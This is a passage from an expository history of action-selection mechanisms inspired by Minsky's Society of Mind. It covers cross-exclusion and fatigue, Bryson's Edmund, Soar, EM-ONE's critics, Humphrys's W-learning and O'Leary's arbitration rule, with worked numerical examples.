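None of Tyrrell's mechanisms deals directly with persistence, and he put a question mark against his own on that point. A small network that Ludlow published in 1980 provides persistence through a form of cross-exclusion in which each activity inhibits its rivals by its own level multiplied by a weight. If the weight is greater than 1, the winner stays in control even after its input has fallen somewhat below a rival's.

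The weight therefore sets how much stronger a competing drive must be before the animal changes its behaviour. With a weight of 1.5, an animal that is eating switches to drinking only when its thirst exceeds one and a half times its hunger. If thirst stays at 0.49, the animal keeps eating until its hunger falls below 0.33.

The lock becomes dangerous when the activity fails. An animal that scrabbles at food behind a rock gets no less hungry, so hunger stays in control. Bruce Blumberg, at the MIT Media Laboratory, therefore combined inhibition with fatigue in his virtual animals of the 1990s. An activity's strength declines while it is in control and recovers while it rests. Suppose hunger starts at 0.6, thirst is 0.5, the inhibition weight is 1.5, and each step of failed scrabbling lowers hunger's effective strength by 0.02. Thirst takes over at the fourteenth step, when hunger has dropped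 to 0.32, and hunger can regain control later, once its strength has recovered.

Inhibition thus sets a minimum time for an activity and fatigue sets a maximum. Travers's self-inhibiting agents have an all-or-nothing version of the maximum. The drawbacks are that each activity needs two more numbers and that a tired animal may abandon a job just before it would have succeeded.

According to Bryson's *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, Blumberg also reduced the number of conflicts by sorting behaviours into classes that use different parts of the body, so that a dog can walk somewhere and look miserable at the same time.

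### Bryson's ordered list

Joanna Bryson doubted that an animal needs to weigh everything at every moment. She wrote a new controller for Tyrrell's world with her own architecture, Edmund, which works like a list ordered by urgency. At each step it acts on the first item whose trigger is true. Fleeing from predators comes first, then mating, finding the way when lost, going home in the evening, looking around, using food and other resources, moving on, and sleeping. Each item can contain a shorter list. After each turn, going home and looking around must rest for at least five steps, a very simple form of fatigue.

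She began with an animal that did nothing but pursue mates. On average it lived for less than half a day and mated just over 2.0 times, about eight times the score of Maes's network. This makes Tyrrell's low score for the network look even worse, because an animal that ignored almost every need did better.

With Bryson's finished controller, Edmund, the simulated animal mated an average of 9.12 times in the standard world, compared with 8.09 times with the extended Rosenblatt and Payton hierarchy. Edmund also did better in the worlds with poorer perception and navigation, but worse in the one with altered movement, with 11.23 matings to the hierarchy's 13.38. The difference across all four worlds was not significant. When Bryson made food much scarcer, the hierarchy's score in the standard world fell to 4.77, while Edmund's was 8.17. Edmund's overall lead became significant, although it again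 did worse in the world with altered movement.

Bryson attributed the result to simplicity. The hierarchy has 264 weights, 75 of them with values other than 1 or −1, whereas Edmund has 26 thresholds and needed about six days of programming. Fewer numbers are easier to set well, and she argued that finding a good design is the main obstacle to building intelligent systems. The comparison was not entirely even, because she had Tyrrell's score as a target and altered her animal after studying the world in which it lost. She also tested 4,400 random settings of six thresholds, which raised the score by a quarter, while Tyrrell had set his weights by hand. The results in the sparse world show that his weights did not suit a change in the food supply, but different weights might have.

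Edmund's success is not evidence for strict winner takes all, though, because the program still combined some needs. The early version kept running into clumsy animals and off cliffs while it chased mates. Bryson fixed this by making the routine that picks a direction toward a mate account for those dangers. Mating still took priority over every item below it on the list, but the choice of heading served two needs at once, as it did for the animal between the cliff and the food. She found no such use for compromise among food, water and the animal's other resources, and in the final version she split the combined routine for using them into separate items.

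## The reviews, the reply and the attempts to build it, 1991 to 2006

In 1991 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published a 78-page review section on *The Society of Mind*. Michael Dyer, Matthew Ginsberg, George Reeke and Stephen Smoliar reviewed the book, and Minsky replied. By then Travers and Maes had each turned part of Minsky's theory into a running program, but nobody had implemented all of it.

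Dyer, who worked on neural networks for language, offered alternatives to Minsky's mechanism for recording which thing plays which role. Suppose a society has an agent for cats, an agent for shoelaces and an agent for attacking. The same three are on whether a cat attacks a shoelace or a shoelace attacks a cat. Minsky gave each role, such as the attacker, a short-term memory that holds whatever currently fills it. According to Singh, Dyer's alternatives included his own semantic networks and SHRUTI, a design by Lokendra Shastri in which the units for a role and for its filler pulse in time with each other. Both are exact enough to program, but they concern what a society can represent, which doesn't settle disagreements between agents, such as Builder and Wrecker's over what to do with the tower.

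Minsky's reply ran to 26 pages and included a new way for agencies to pass complicated ideas to one another. The sender rebuilds the idea step by step in its own terms, and each step produces a signal. For each signal, the receiver carries out the corresponding step in its own terms. Builder could use this method to tell Wrecker that one more block would make a louder crash, and Wrecker would end up with its own version of the plan.

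The method works only if both sides agree well enough on what the signals mean. In the 1970s, Minsky and Papert thought most agents were too simple for that, so the method suits only larger agencies. It helps explain how Builder and Wrecker could bargain, as Minsky suggested in 1986, but not what happens if Wrecker understands the offer and refuses it.

### The argument from diversity

By the time of the reviews, Minsky also had a general reason to distrust any single formalism. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Minsky (1990) wrote that the brain's abilities come from thousands of specialised systems that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. He thought nobody could understand such an organisation by copying particle physicists' search for the simplest unifying ideas. In Scientific American's *The Many Minds of Marvin Minsky (R.I.P.)*, he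 blamed "physics envy" for AI's failure to keep its early promises. In *An architecture for combining ways to think*, Singh and Minsky used the same argument to explain why computers lacked common sense. They wrote that researchers kept looking for one representation or one method of inference, when none could cover everything people reason about.

This is a good argument against a single equation or rule of inference for the whole mind, and the block-copying robot, on which no single method worked, gives it some support. But it doesn't follow that each mechanism has to stay vague. A K-line is a list of agents, and cross-exclusion needs a number for how strongly the agents inhibit one another. Someone could define both exactly without assuming that they work in the same way or that either explains language. Brooks's robot Allen already used fixed priority at one point in its wiring and blending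 at another, and both were exactly defined.

Cyc, a database that held over a million everyday facts and rules by 2003, shows that a system can also represent disagreement precisely. Its designers divided it into "microtheories", which Singh compares to Minsky's agencies. Each has its own assumptions and is internally consistent, but any two may contradict each other. Explicit rules translate statements between them. Cyc has no body to control, so these contradictions can remain indefinitely.

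A creature's agencies share one pair of legs, so however different they are inside, some rule has to turn their outputs into one movement. Minsky could reply that a brain may use different rules in different places, which is plausible, but each of those rules would still have to produce a definite result.

A better defence of Minsky is that precisely specified parts can combine in ways nobody foresees. Maes defined every step of her network, and it still sent a hungry animal away from its food. But Tyrrell could find that fault only because Maes had written the rules down.

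### The comparison with Soar

Newell took the opposite approach in his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*, which presented Soar, a program meant to produce a wide range of thinking from a few basic mechanisms. Soar works by choosing among possible steps. If its knowledge isn't enough to pick one, it reaches an *impasse* and treats the choice as a new problem. Once it solves that problem, a process called *chunking* stores the result as a rule, so that the same impasse need not arise again.

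Minsky reviewed Newell's book in 1993 and, Singh reports, noticed that chunking resembles making a K-line, and that an impasse resembles the moment when a mental manager responds to a conflict by bringing in new agents. The second resemblance depends on which version of the principle of noncompromise is meant. In the 1986 version, a long quarrel between Builder and Wrecker can end with the child leaving the blocks to eat, whereas a tie in Soar leads to more work on the same choice, for instance by predicting what each step would do. In Singh's reading, which is closer to Soar, the manager treats a conflict as a sign that the problem needs a different description, and looks for a third agent whose point of view removes the conflict. This reading fits the child with the water jars much better than the child with the tower.

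Singh calls it "most curious" that Soar had a series of implementations while the Society of Mind had none. He describes the deeper disagreement as almost philosophical. Soar's developers wanted the smallest set of mechanisms that would support the widest range of thought. Minsky held that any set makes some things easy to build and others hard, so the useful question is how to get several architectures to work together. Singh adds that people could build a society of agents on top of Soar but typically do not.

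That suggests Soar and Minsky's society were less opposed than they seemed. Soar already specified what happens when two options tie, so its users started with a working program. Anyone who wanted to build Minsky's society first had to invent the margins, delays and recovery rates that the book leaves out. Soar's record is therefore fair evidence that a theory needs exact rules before people will build on it, but it is weak evidence on whether the mind has few mechanisms or many.

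### Hearn's creature

Hearn (2001), in *Building Grounded Abstractions for Artificial Intelligence Programming*, admired the theory but complained that without mechanisms one can build and test, "it is hard to know precisely what the abstractions mean". So Hearn built a simulated creature from the parts described in Minsky's book. It lives in a flat world of walls, coloured boxes, blocks and wandering food. Its main task is to put each block into the box of the same colour, but it also gets hungry and feels pain when it hits a wall.

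About 350 units control the creature. Each computes a weighted sum of its inputs, although many units stand for larger circuits that Hearn designed but did not simulate in detail. Sorting blocks, avoiding hunger and avoiding pain are cross-excluding goals, so only one of them controls the creature at a time. Steering round obstacles can run alongside any of them. As in Ludlow's network, the inhibitory weights are greater than 1, so the goal in control is hard to dislodge.

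Two other devices deal with timing. Pain takes control at once but stops as soon as the creature backs away from the wall, so the earlier goal could send it straight back. Hearn added a "hurt" unit whose value fades gradually and keeps the creature retreating for a while. A boredom unit builds up whenever the creature is not moving forward. At a critical level it picks a distant place as the next target, which usually helps a creature that has been looking for food where there is none. This works better than Allen's Whenlook because the creature searches somewhere new.

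The creature also uses Minsky's idea that strong links should override weak ones. A general routine for carrying things has weakly active defaults for what to fetch and where to take it. When the creature sorts blocks, it cannot know which box a block belongs in until it has picked the block up. The sorting goal therefore supplies its own instructions for finding the destination, and these override the default through cross-exclusion.

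Hearn tried updating the units in three ways (all at once, in random order and in a fixed order) and found that the behaviour changed little. This was a useful check because a brain has no central clock to keep its parts in step. But Hearn gives no scores and doesn't compare the program with another design, so it shows that these parts can work together, but not that they work better than an alternative such as Bryson's ordered list.

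The creature learns nothing permanent, and Hearn encoded its map of the world by hand. The program also leaves out level-bands, which Hearn calls one of the most powerful but "least well specified" parts of the theory. Hearn postponed work on learning on the grounds that nobody can design a way to learn a structure before knowing what the structure should be. That order of work is sensible, but in Minsky's book children acquire managers and censors by learning, and the creature has neither.

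### Critics that choose a way to think

Meanwhile, Minsky was working on a sequel, *The Emotion Machine*, which came out in 2006. It centres on the *critic-selector model*, in which a critic recognises a type of problem and a selector turns on a set of mental resources suited to that problem. Singh describes the selector as a K-line with a larger role, so a critic and its selector amount to a condition and a list of agents to switch on. Minsky thought emotional states work the same way, each turning some resources on and others off.

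Some critics mainly stop things. The sequel adds the *corrector* to the suppressors and censors of the 1986 book. A corrector acts later than either, for example when a hand is already moving toward a flame.

The model also changes how conflicts can be resolved. In the 1986 book, control passed to whichever agent was stronger, or to an outsider such as Eat. With critics, an agent can recognise a conflict as a type of problem, so the response can fit the case. A critic that noticed two goals competing for the same blocks could select bargaining or taking turns. But several critics may respond at once. If a cup is falling toward the flame, one critic may call for catching it while a corrector calls for pulling the hand back. The problem of arbitration therefore moves from the agents to their critics, and anyone who programs the model has to specify how to resolve conflicts between critics.

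### Two robots and a table

Singh's doctoral thesis, *EM-ONE* (2005), which Minsky supervised, turned the model into a program that controls two simulated one-armed robots, Green and Pink. Singh finished it a year before Minsky's sequel, *The Emotion Machine*, appeared.

Green wants to finish a table that is missing a leg. It tries to attach a stick, fails, and calls Pink for help. Pink, which has not been watching, sees Green beside the table with a stick, infers that Green is taking the table apart, and starts to pull off another leg. Green complains, realises that Pink missed the first attempt, and tries again while Pink watches. Pink now understands and lifts the table, and Green attaches the leg.

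The program's knowledge is a small collection of stories that Singh wrote by hand in a formal notation. In one, Pink wants a stick attached to a board, sees that it is not, attaches it, and sees that it now is. When Green wants a leg on the table, a critic matches the difference between what Green sees and what Green wants to the one in the story, and proposes the action Pink took. Singh planned six layers of critics, each responding to problems in the layers below, and built three.

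| Layer | What its critics respond to | In the program? |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | A difference between what the robot sees and what it wants | Yes |
| Deliberative | Gaps and contradictions in a predicted course of events | Yes |
| Reflective | Mistakes in recent reasoning | Yes |
| Self-reflective | Plans beyond the robot's own abilities | No |
| Self-conscious | Failing at something that others expect the robot to manage | No |
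| Self-ideals | Actions that go against the robot's values | No |

A separate group, the *metacritics*, controls which of the others run. For example, if several actions are possible and none is clearly best, a metacritic makes the program reject those with unacceptable consequences. Metacritics can also switch off the upper layers, which leaves a robot that only reacts.

Singh suggests that one way to choose between two competing explanations is to count how many deliberative critics object to each. Suppose one critic objects to "Green is taking the table apart" and two object to "Green is adding a leg", because Pink has seen nobody try to add one. Pink accepts the first explanation and pulls at a leg. Green then tries again to add a leg, which removes the objections to the second explanation, and Pink changes its mind.

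Minsky had complained in 1988 that you cannot tell from a total what went into it. EM-ONE avoids this problem by recording every critic that ran and what it did. If a prediction fails, a reflective critic can trace the failure to the critic that made a false assumption and change that critic so that it does not repeat the mistake.

The stories can also conflict with one another. In one, Green grasps a stick that Pink is holding, and Pink lets go. In another, Green grasps a stick that Pink wants, and Pink says "No". A robot that looks up what happens when somebody grabs a stick could find either. Singh admits that a single story may describe the exception rather than the rule. The deliberative layer prefers predictions that fit the known stories, leave no gaps in the chain of causes and are relevant to the present situation, but these preferences can also conflict.

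Singh got the critics to cooperate partly by writing all the critics and stories in one notation, which makes it easy for one critic to use another's results. In doing so he gave up the different internal languages that Minsky had insisted on for his agents. Much of Minsky's theory is about the difficulty of getting such agents to work together. The future work listed in the thesis includes reasoning modules of different kinds, several linked representations of the same thing, and learning stories and critics from experience.

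Nick Cassimatis, from the same research group, kept the different representations. In *Polyscheme*, specialists with different methods all focus on the same thing at the same moment, and each can use an "attraction" to propose what the group should consider next. The specialists therefore compete for attention, and they need not share a method of reasoning as long as they can all consider the same thing.

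EM-ONE is the fullest version of Minsky's later theory from these years, but the evidence for it is one detailed scenario in a world with few kinds of object. The scenario shows that critics can watch and repair other critics in a running program, but not whether they would still help with thousands of stories, many of which contradict one another.

### Why nobody built the whole theory

In 2003 Singh gave several reasons. Minsky had scattered the mechanisms through the book and left many details for others, who were slow to fill them in. He also thought the book was ahead of its time, because few researchers of the 1980s and 1990s could work comfortably across learning, language, perception and action, and the field was splitting into specialities that no longer shared a vocabulary.

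The last reason explains less than the others, because Soar was about as ambitious and people built it during the same years. Singh's thesis also weakens the excuse in Minsky's glossary that computers had been too small and slow, since he says he could have built EM-ONE with the technology of the early 1970s. The glossary's other explanation, that the theories were not specified clearly enough, is much more convincing.

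Brooks's Behavior Language of 1990 and a later language by Hearn both let a programmer work with parts as small as Minsky's agents. Brooks's language compiles programs into simple machines like those on his robots, and Hearn's uses K-lines as its basic element. But Singh found it hard to see how anyone could conveniently describe a large agency in such a language and still have it reduce to K-lines.

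Builders also could not simply put many different agents together and let them run. In a *blackboard system*, a standard design for combining unlike programs, each program reads from and writes to a shared store. Singh notes that this design may work for a few programs, but that nobody had built a system with thousands. Most of the programs would not understand what the others wrote, those that did would often conflict, and the design has no special way to settle conflicts. Singh proposed adding more managers that know which kind of knowledge to use when.

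Researchers had more success when they took a single mechanism and gave it exact rules. In 1983 Jaime Carbonell used the K-line theory to develop *derivational analogy*, in which a program facing a new problem goes back over the whole search that solved an old one, including the branches that failed. The method became a standard part of case-based reasoning, which solves new problems by adapting old solutions. The critic-selector model also had a successor in Funk2, a programming language for tracing what happens inside a large system of critics. Morgan (2013) lists a 2009 paper on Funk2. Its author, Bo Morgan, had built much of the world in which Green and Pink put up their table.

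## A society of reinforcement learners, 1995 to 2005

In the mid-1990s Mark Humphrys, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, isolated another mechanism, the contest for control of the body, and gave it exact rules. Travers, Maes and Tyrrell had all set priorities or weights by hand, but Humphrys wanted the agents to learn how strongly to compete. In *W-learning* (1995), he started from Brooks's layered robots, dropped the ranking of the layers and made each layer compete with all the others. He subtitled a preprint of the same year *A simple RL-based Society of Mind* (RL is reinforcement learning).

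In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards by trial and error. At each step it observes the *state* of the world, *x*, takes an *action*, *a*, receives a number called the *reward*, *r*, and observes the next state, *y*. In *Q-learning*, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, the program keeps a number *Q*(*x*, *a*) for every pair of state and action. This *Q-value* estimates the total future reward from taking *a* in *x* and acting as well as possible afterwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.6 and reaching a waterhole earns a reward of 1, the step that reaches it has a value of 1, the step before it 0.6 and the one before that 0.36. After every step the program moves *Q*(*x*, *a*) toward *r* plus γ times the highest Q-value in *y*, so the value of the waterhole gradually spreads back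 along the path to it.

An ordinary Q-learner uses its Q-values only to rank its actions. Humphrys saw that the gaps between these values are useful too, because they measure how much a learner would lose if something else chose the action.

### Bidding the loss

In the doctoral thesis *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, Humphrys (1997) set out to provide "fully-specified and general-purpose algorithms" in place of conceptual models that nobody could implement. Humphrys takes the word "agent" from Minsky, but the agents in the thesis can do much more than most of Minsky's. Each is a complete Q-learner with its own rewards, and could control the whole body if it were alone.

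The agents first learn their Q-values. They then compete by a method called *W-learning*, which works as follows in each state *x*:

1. Each agent *i* proposes the action *a*ᵢ that has its highest Q-value, together with a bid, *W*ᵢ(*x*).
2. The body carries out the action of the highest bidder.
3. The world moves to state *y*, and each agent receives its own reward, *r*ᵢ.
4. Every agent except the winner works out how much it lost by not being in control, and moves its bid toward that loss.

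The update rule for the losing agents is

*W*ᵢ(*x*) := (1 − α) *W*ᵢ(*x*) + α [*Q*ᵢ(*x*, *a*ᵢ) − (*r*ᵢ + γ*V*ᵢ(*y*))]

where *V*ᵢ(*y*) is the agent's highest Q-value in the new state. The part in square brackets is what the agent expected from its own action minus what it got from the winner's. The learning rate α is 1 for the first update, then ½, then ⅓ and so on, which makes the bid an average of the losses so far. The agent needs no information about its rivals or their goals.

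Simpler rules do not converge. If every loser just raised its bid, the bids would grow without limit. If the winner also lowered its bid, control would pass back and forth indefinitely. The winner cannot use the update rule either, because its own action causes it no loss on average, so its bid would fall toward zero until another agent outbid it.

Suppose agent 1 values action *a* at 5 and *b* at 4.8, while agent 2 values *a* at 0 and *b* at 3. Both bids start at zero, and agent 1 happens to win. The body does *a*, so agent 2 loses 3 and bids 3 the next time the same state comes up. Agent 2 then wins, and the body does *b*. Agent 1 loses only 0.2, which is too little to outbid agent 2, so the body keeps doing *b* in that state. A rule that followed the largest Q-value would pick *a*, and the two agents together would get 5 instead of 7.8.

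Humphrys shows that multiplying agent 2's rewards until it wins does not repair the largest-Q rule, because an agent that needs another to give way in one state often has to give way itself in another. Suppose the roles are reversed in a second state, where agent 2 values *a* at 5 and *b* at 4.8, and agent 1 values them at 0 and 3. Action *b* is the sensible choice in both states. For the largest Q-value to pick *b*, the multiplier has to be more than 5/3 in the first state but less than 3/5 in the second. W-learning picks *b* in both without any adjustment.

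The bids settle because an agent takes control only when its loss is larger than the leader's bid. Humphrys proved that if the losses are known, the contest among *n* agents ends within *n* steps. But the result can depend on which agent starts. Suppose that agent 1 loses 3 whenever agent 2 is in control, agent 2 loses 9 whenever agent 3 is in control, and there are no other losses. If agent 2 starts, agent 1 takes control with a bid of 3 and keeps it, since no other agent then loses anything. If agent 3 starts, agent 2 takes control with a bid of 9, and agent 1's loss of 3 is too small to displace it.

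When all the agents choose from the same list of actions, a program can avoid this by comparing their Q-values directly. Humphrys's rule for that case is to *minimise the worst unhappiness*, where "unhappiness" means loss. The program finds the largest loss that each action would cause any agent, and takes the action for which that loss is smallest. In the three-agent example, it always picks agent 1's action. W-learning approximates this rule for agents that cannot evaluate one another's actions and have to learn their losses by being overruled.

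### Totals and switches

An alternative is to add up every agent's Q-values for each action and take the action with the largest total, roughly as Rosenblatt and Payton's scheme did with preferences. Humphrys objects that many mildly interested agents can then outweigh one agent in a crisis. Suppose one agent values *a* at 10 and *b* at 0, and six others value *a* at 3 and *b* at 5. The totals are 28 and 30, so the body does *b*, and the first agent may never get another chance. Minimising the worst loss selects *a*, and no agent loses more than 2.

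Totals also cause dithering, because a Q-value is calculated as if the agent will stay in control until it reaches its reward. Suppose γ is 0.6, and one agent can collect a reward of 1 immediately. Five others are each three steps away from a reward of the same size, and their routes begin with the same step in another direction. Giving way for one step would lose the first agent 0.4 and each of the others about 0.086, or 0.43 for the five together, so moving away from the immediate reward gives the smaller total loss. If the five routes then diverge, the body may turn again before any agent collects a reward.

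Maximising the total sometimes works better. If one action nearly satisfies three agents out of four, giving in to the fourth can leave the other three much worse off. Humphrys replies that crises seldom coincide, since a state that is critical for one agent is usually unimportant to the others. This is plausible for a robot with unrelated chores, but he did not test it, and agents that all depend on one battery would reach a crisis at the same time.

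Long-Ji Lin had proposed a *learned switch*, an additional Q-learner that learns which agent to put in control in each state. Of these methods, it is the most like one of Minsky's managers. It needs a single reward for the whole creature, and its input must include everything that any of the agents can sense.

### The ant and the house robot

Humphrys first tried W-learning on a simulated ant that had to carry food to its nest and avoid a predator on a 10 by 10 grid. One agent got a reward for picking up food, one for arriving at the nest and one for shaking off the predator. None had foraging as its goal. When the ant carried nothing, the food agent bid between 0.084 and 0.195, and the nest agent never bid more than 0.083. Once the ant had picked up food, the food agent's bids fell below zero, and the nest agent took over unless the predator agent outbid it. The ant then went home, where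 the food agent's bids rose again.

The ant did about as well as programs that Humphrys wrote by hand. Changing the size of one reward changed how the ant behaved. When the predator agent's reward rose from 0.17 to 1.23, while the other rewards stayed almost the same, the share of states that it won rose from 16 to 49 per cent.

The second test used a simulated house robot that had to vacuum, put out fires, watch strangers, keep out of the family's way and return to a socket to recharge. It could sense the direction of nearby things but not their distance. It scored 5 points for putting out a fire and 1 for picking up dirt, and lost 1 for getting in the family's way and a small amount for every step that a fire burned or a stranger went unwatched. W-learning and the largest-Q rule used eight agents, each with one simple reward.

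Humphrys also tested a faster version, *negotiated W-learning*, in which the agents decide the winner again at every step. The program puts a random agent in the lead, calculates what each of the others would lose, gives the lead to the one with the largest loss, and repeats until no agent's loss exceeds the leader's bid. With eight agents this could take nine rounds, but it took 2.3 on average.

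| Method | Points per 100 steps | Values in the full tables |
|---|---|---|
| One Q-learner for everything | 6.285 | 10.8 million |
| Best hand-written program | 8.612 | none |
| W-learning, each agent bidding on its own senses | 13.446 | 1,600 |
| Learned switch | 13.641 | 9.6 million |
| W-learning, each agent bidding on the full state | 14.871 | 9.6 million |
| Largest Q-value | 15.313 | 1,440 |
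| Negotiated W-learning | 18.212 | 1,440 |

Methods with millions of values used neural networks instead of tables, which is one reason the single learner did so badly. With a complete table and unlimited time, a Q-learner would in theory do at least as well as any other method, but neither is available in practice.

Plain W-learning lost to the largest-Q rule, which does not fit well with the argument about agents 1 and 2. Humphrys gives two explanations. First, an agent that bids using only its own senses has to make the same bid in many different situations. The fire agent bids the same amount for smoke in a given direction whether or not the dirt agent is heading that way. Second, the dilemma in the example seldom arose in the house, because actions are moves in compass directions, and when several moves are nearly equally good for one agent, they tend to be nearly equally good for its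 rival too.

The comparison also has weaknesses. For the bottom two methods and both forms of W-learning, Humphrys set the sizes of the agents' rewards with a genetic algorithm, a search that breeds new candidates from the best so far. It used a population of 60 over 30 generations and judged candidates by the same points system as the final scores. So although the agents never learned from the overall score, their rewards were tuned to it, and choosing the best of so many noisy trials inflates a method's score. The single learner and the switch were not tuned this way, and the switch had only five agents. Negotiated W-learning's lead over the largest-Q rule is better evidence, because Humphrys tuned both with the same search. He never tested the pure rule of minimising the worst unhappiness, or the rule of adding up the totals.

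### Persistence without a timer

Humphrys argues that bidding the loss also deals with Minsky's hungry and thirsty animal. Giving way for one step delays a reward by one step. If a reward of size *R* is *n* steps away, the loss is γⁿ(1 − γ)*R*, so the bid rises as the goal gets nearer. With γ at 0.6, the hunger agent of an animal standing on food bids 0.4 times the value of eating. If the lake is five steps away, the thirst agent bids 0.03 times the value of drinking. The animal would leave the food only if drinking were worth about thirteen times as much as eating.

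Here the distance and γ determine the margin that Minsky left open, and it can be far too large. If the lake is ten steps away and γ is 0.6, drinking has to be worth about 165 times as much as eating before the animal leaves its food, so it might stay until it was dangerously thirsty. With γ at 0.95, the figure drops to 1.7. The designer no longer sets the margin directly but still influences it by choosing γ. Humphrys did not simulate the animal.

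### Censors and understudies

*The general form of a Society of Mind based on Reinforcement Learning*, the last chapter of Humphrys's thesis, recreates Minsky's censor as an agent trained only to look for disasters. Suppose its only reward is −10 for going over a cliff. On open ground it loses nothing whichever agent is in control, so it bids nothing and a more careless agent runs the robot. At the edge, a step forward would bring the −10, so it outbids almost any other agent. It may also have a sensor for cliffs that the careless agent lacks.

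This censor acts later than Minsky's, intervening only at the last safe moment. Two steps from the edge, its Q-values don't penalise a step forward, because they assume that it can take over and turn back next time. It also takes control outright, so the body does what the specialist proposes even if the careless agent had chosen a different safe action. The censor learns from falls, so the robot has to go over the edge before the censor is useful.

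The same arithmetic makes an agent drop out when another is doing its job. In the house robot, one agent was rewarded for identifying people and another for keeping strangers in sight. The second also approached unidentified people, so the first did better when it lost the bidding. Its bids were negative in seven of the eight compass directions. In the eighth, for no obvious reason, it bid 0.240 and the stranger-watching agent dropped out instead. If either agent broke, the other's bids would rise until it did the work itself, though perhaps less well.

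This avoids the counting problem that Tyrrell found in Maes's network. Three agents with the same purpose are no stronger than one, because two of them stop competing as soon as the third wins.

### Agents that use other agents

An agent can benefit from a better one in this way only if the better one wins. A specialist in exploring, for example, may have too small a reward to ever win by itself. In *nested W-learning*, which builds on work by Bruce Digney, each agent can also learn a Q-value for "do whatever agent *k* proposes". A food agent with no food in sight can then choose "do whatever Explore proposes" and bid for that action itself. Minsky's Thirst exploits See in a similar way.

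Nesting can produce an infinite loop. If agent 1's best choice is to do what agent 2 proposes, and agent 2's is to do what agent 1 proposes, neither ever chooses an action. Humphrys suggests two solutions. The agents can choose partly at random, favouring better options, so that one of them eventually picks an action of its own. Alternatively, the designer can arrange the agents so that no chain of calls leads back to its start.

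The *feudal* form, which comes from Watkins, uses explicit orders. A master agent names a state, and a slave agent gets its reward for bringing that state about. The slave has no goals of its own and never bids. In the ant's world, the food agent could order the nest agent to get rid of the food the ant is carrying, so that it can collect more. Humphrys calculated that the pair would need 544 stored values, compared with 1,620 for one food agent that sensed everything and did the whole job. He proposed both forms as further work and reported no experiments with either.

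### Whose loss is bigger?

All of this depends on comparing one agent's loss with another's, which makes sense only if their rewards share a scale. Multiplying agent 1's rewards by 100 in the earlier example makes it value *a* at 500 and *b* at 480. Alone, it would behave exactly as before. But its loss from *b* is now 20, so it outbids agent 2 and the body does *a*.

Humphrys answers that this is no real restriction, because the designer has to adjust the agents' rewards relative to one another anyway. A creature needs some strong agents and some weak ones, and the size of an agent's rewards sets its strength. Humphrys also considers dividing each loss by the spread of the agent's Q-values. Multiplying the agent's rewards by 100 would then multiply both the loss and the spread by 100 and leave the result unchanged, so the designer could no longer make an agent stronger by increasing its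 rewards.

The answer works when an engineer can watch the whole robot and adjust the rewards. W-learning agents learn which states to compete for, but someone else has to decide how much each agent matters, and in a mind that acquires new agents there may be nobody to do it. Humphrys concedes that a random generator of new agents could produce one with enormous rewards, which would take over and turn the creature into a "zombie". A later impossibility result for modular learners covers the case where nobody can put the learners' values on one scale.

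### A society of many authors

The problem of scale gets worse when the agents have different designers. Humphrys later proposed the World-Wide-Mind, in which researchers would put their agents online as web services so that others could combine them into societies. In 2005 Ciarán O'Leary, of the Dublin Institute of Technology, tried to give such agents a common interface. In *Reuse and arbitration in diverse Societies of Mind*, each agent returns some or all of six items: an action, whether to take or avoid it, the goal it serves, its priority, the number of steps to the goal, and how many steps the agent will wait for control.

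The priority ranks only an agent's own proposals, so O'Leary never has to compare one author's rewards with another's. Waiting times can be compared because a step is the same length for every agent. O'Leary's arbitration rule goes through the agents in a fixed order and takes the first action that cannot wait. If there is none, it looks for actions that can wait one step, then two, and so on. Lower-ranked agents break ties.

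O'Leary tested the rule in Tyrrell's simulated world with five agents: a lookout, a mater, a maintainer, a hunter and a navigator. In the standard world the animal mated 6.86 times on average, compared with 7.11 for the drives mechanism and 7.74 for the extended Rosenblatt and Payton hierarchy, both of which O'Leary reran. With scarce food it mated 4.18 times, about half of what Bryson's controller had scored.

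These are respectable results for a rule that uses so little information, at least where food is plentiful. But they are little evidence that the rule would work for agents written by different people, because O'Leary built all five agents for this one world, and the paper acknowledges that reusing agents not designed to work together is still difficult. An agent's author could also declare a waiting time of zero for every action, without penalty, and beat every agent lower in the order. One remedy is an auction in which agents pay for control.

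## Mutual inhibition as equations, and the brain's selector, 1999 to 2007

Humphrys's and O'Leary's agents each submit a bid or a waiting time, and a separate rule picks the winner. In Minsky's cross-exclusion, each agent instead inhibits all the others directly until only one is active. Minsky described this in words, but two short equations make it exact enough to check.

Call the activities of hunger and thirst *x*₁ and *x*₂ and their urgencies *u*₁ and *u*₂, and let *w* be the strength with which each inhibits the other. Then

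d*x*₁/d*t* = −*x*₁ + max(0, *u*₁ − *w* *x*₂)

d*x*₂/d*t* = −*x*₂ + max(0, *u*₂ − *w* *x*₁)

The first term makes an agent's activity decay. The second drives it up at a rate equal to the agent's urgency minus *w* times its rival's activity, or zero if that difference is negative. An agent without a rival settles at its own urgency. The unit of time is the agents' response time, in which an agent that receives no drive loses about 63 per cent of its activity.

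### Inhibition weaker and stronger than 1

If both agents stay active, they stop changing when *x*₁ = (*u*₁ − *w* *u*₂)/(1 − *w*²) and *x*₂ = (*u*₂ − *w* *u*₁)/(1 − *w*²). Suppose hunger has an urgency of 1.0, thirst has 0.9, and *w* is 0.5. Hunger settles at 0.55/0.75, or about 0.73, and thirst at 0.40/0.75, or about 0.53. Each weakens the other, but both stay active, and they reach these values whichever was more active at the start.

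Subtracting the second equation from the first shows why. While both agents receive some drive, hunger's lead, *d* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, changes at the rate (*w* − 1)*d* + (*u*₁ − *u*₂). If *w* is less than 1, a lead tends to shrink, and here it settles at 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If *w* is greater than 1, a lead reinforces itself. With *w* at 2, hunger rises to 1.0 and thirst falls to zero, because its drive would be 0.9 − 2 × 1.0, which is below zero.

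Minsky's claim that even a small initial difference ends with the leader locking out the others therefore holds only when *w* is greater than 1, a condition he does not mention in his text. Weaker inhibition can still silence a rival, but only one that is far behind. When *w* is 0.5, the rival's urgency must be less than half the leader's.

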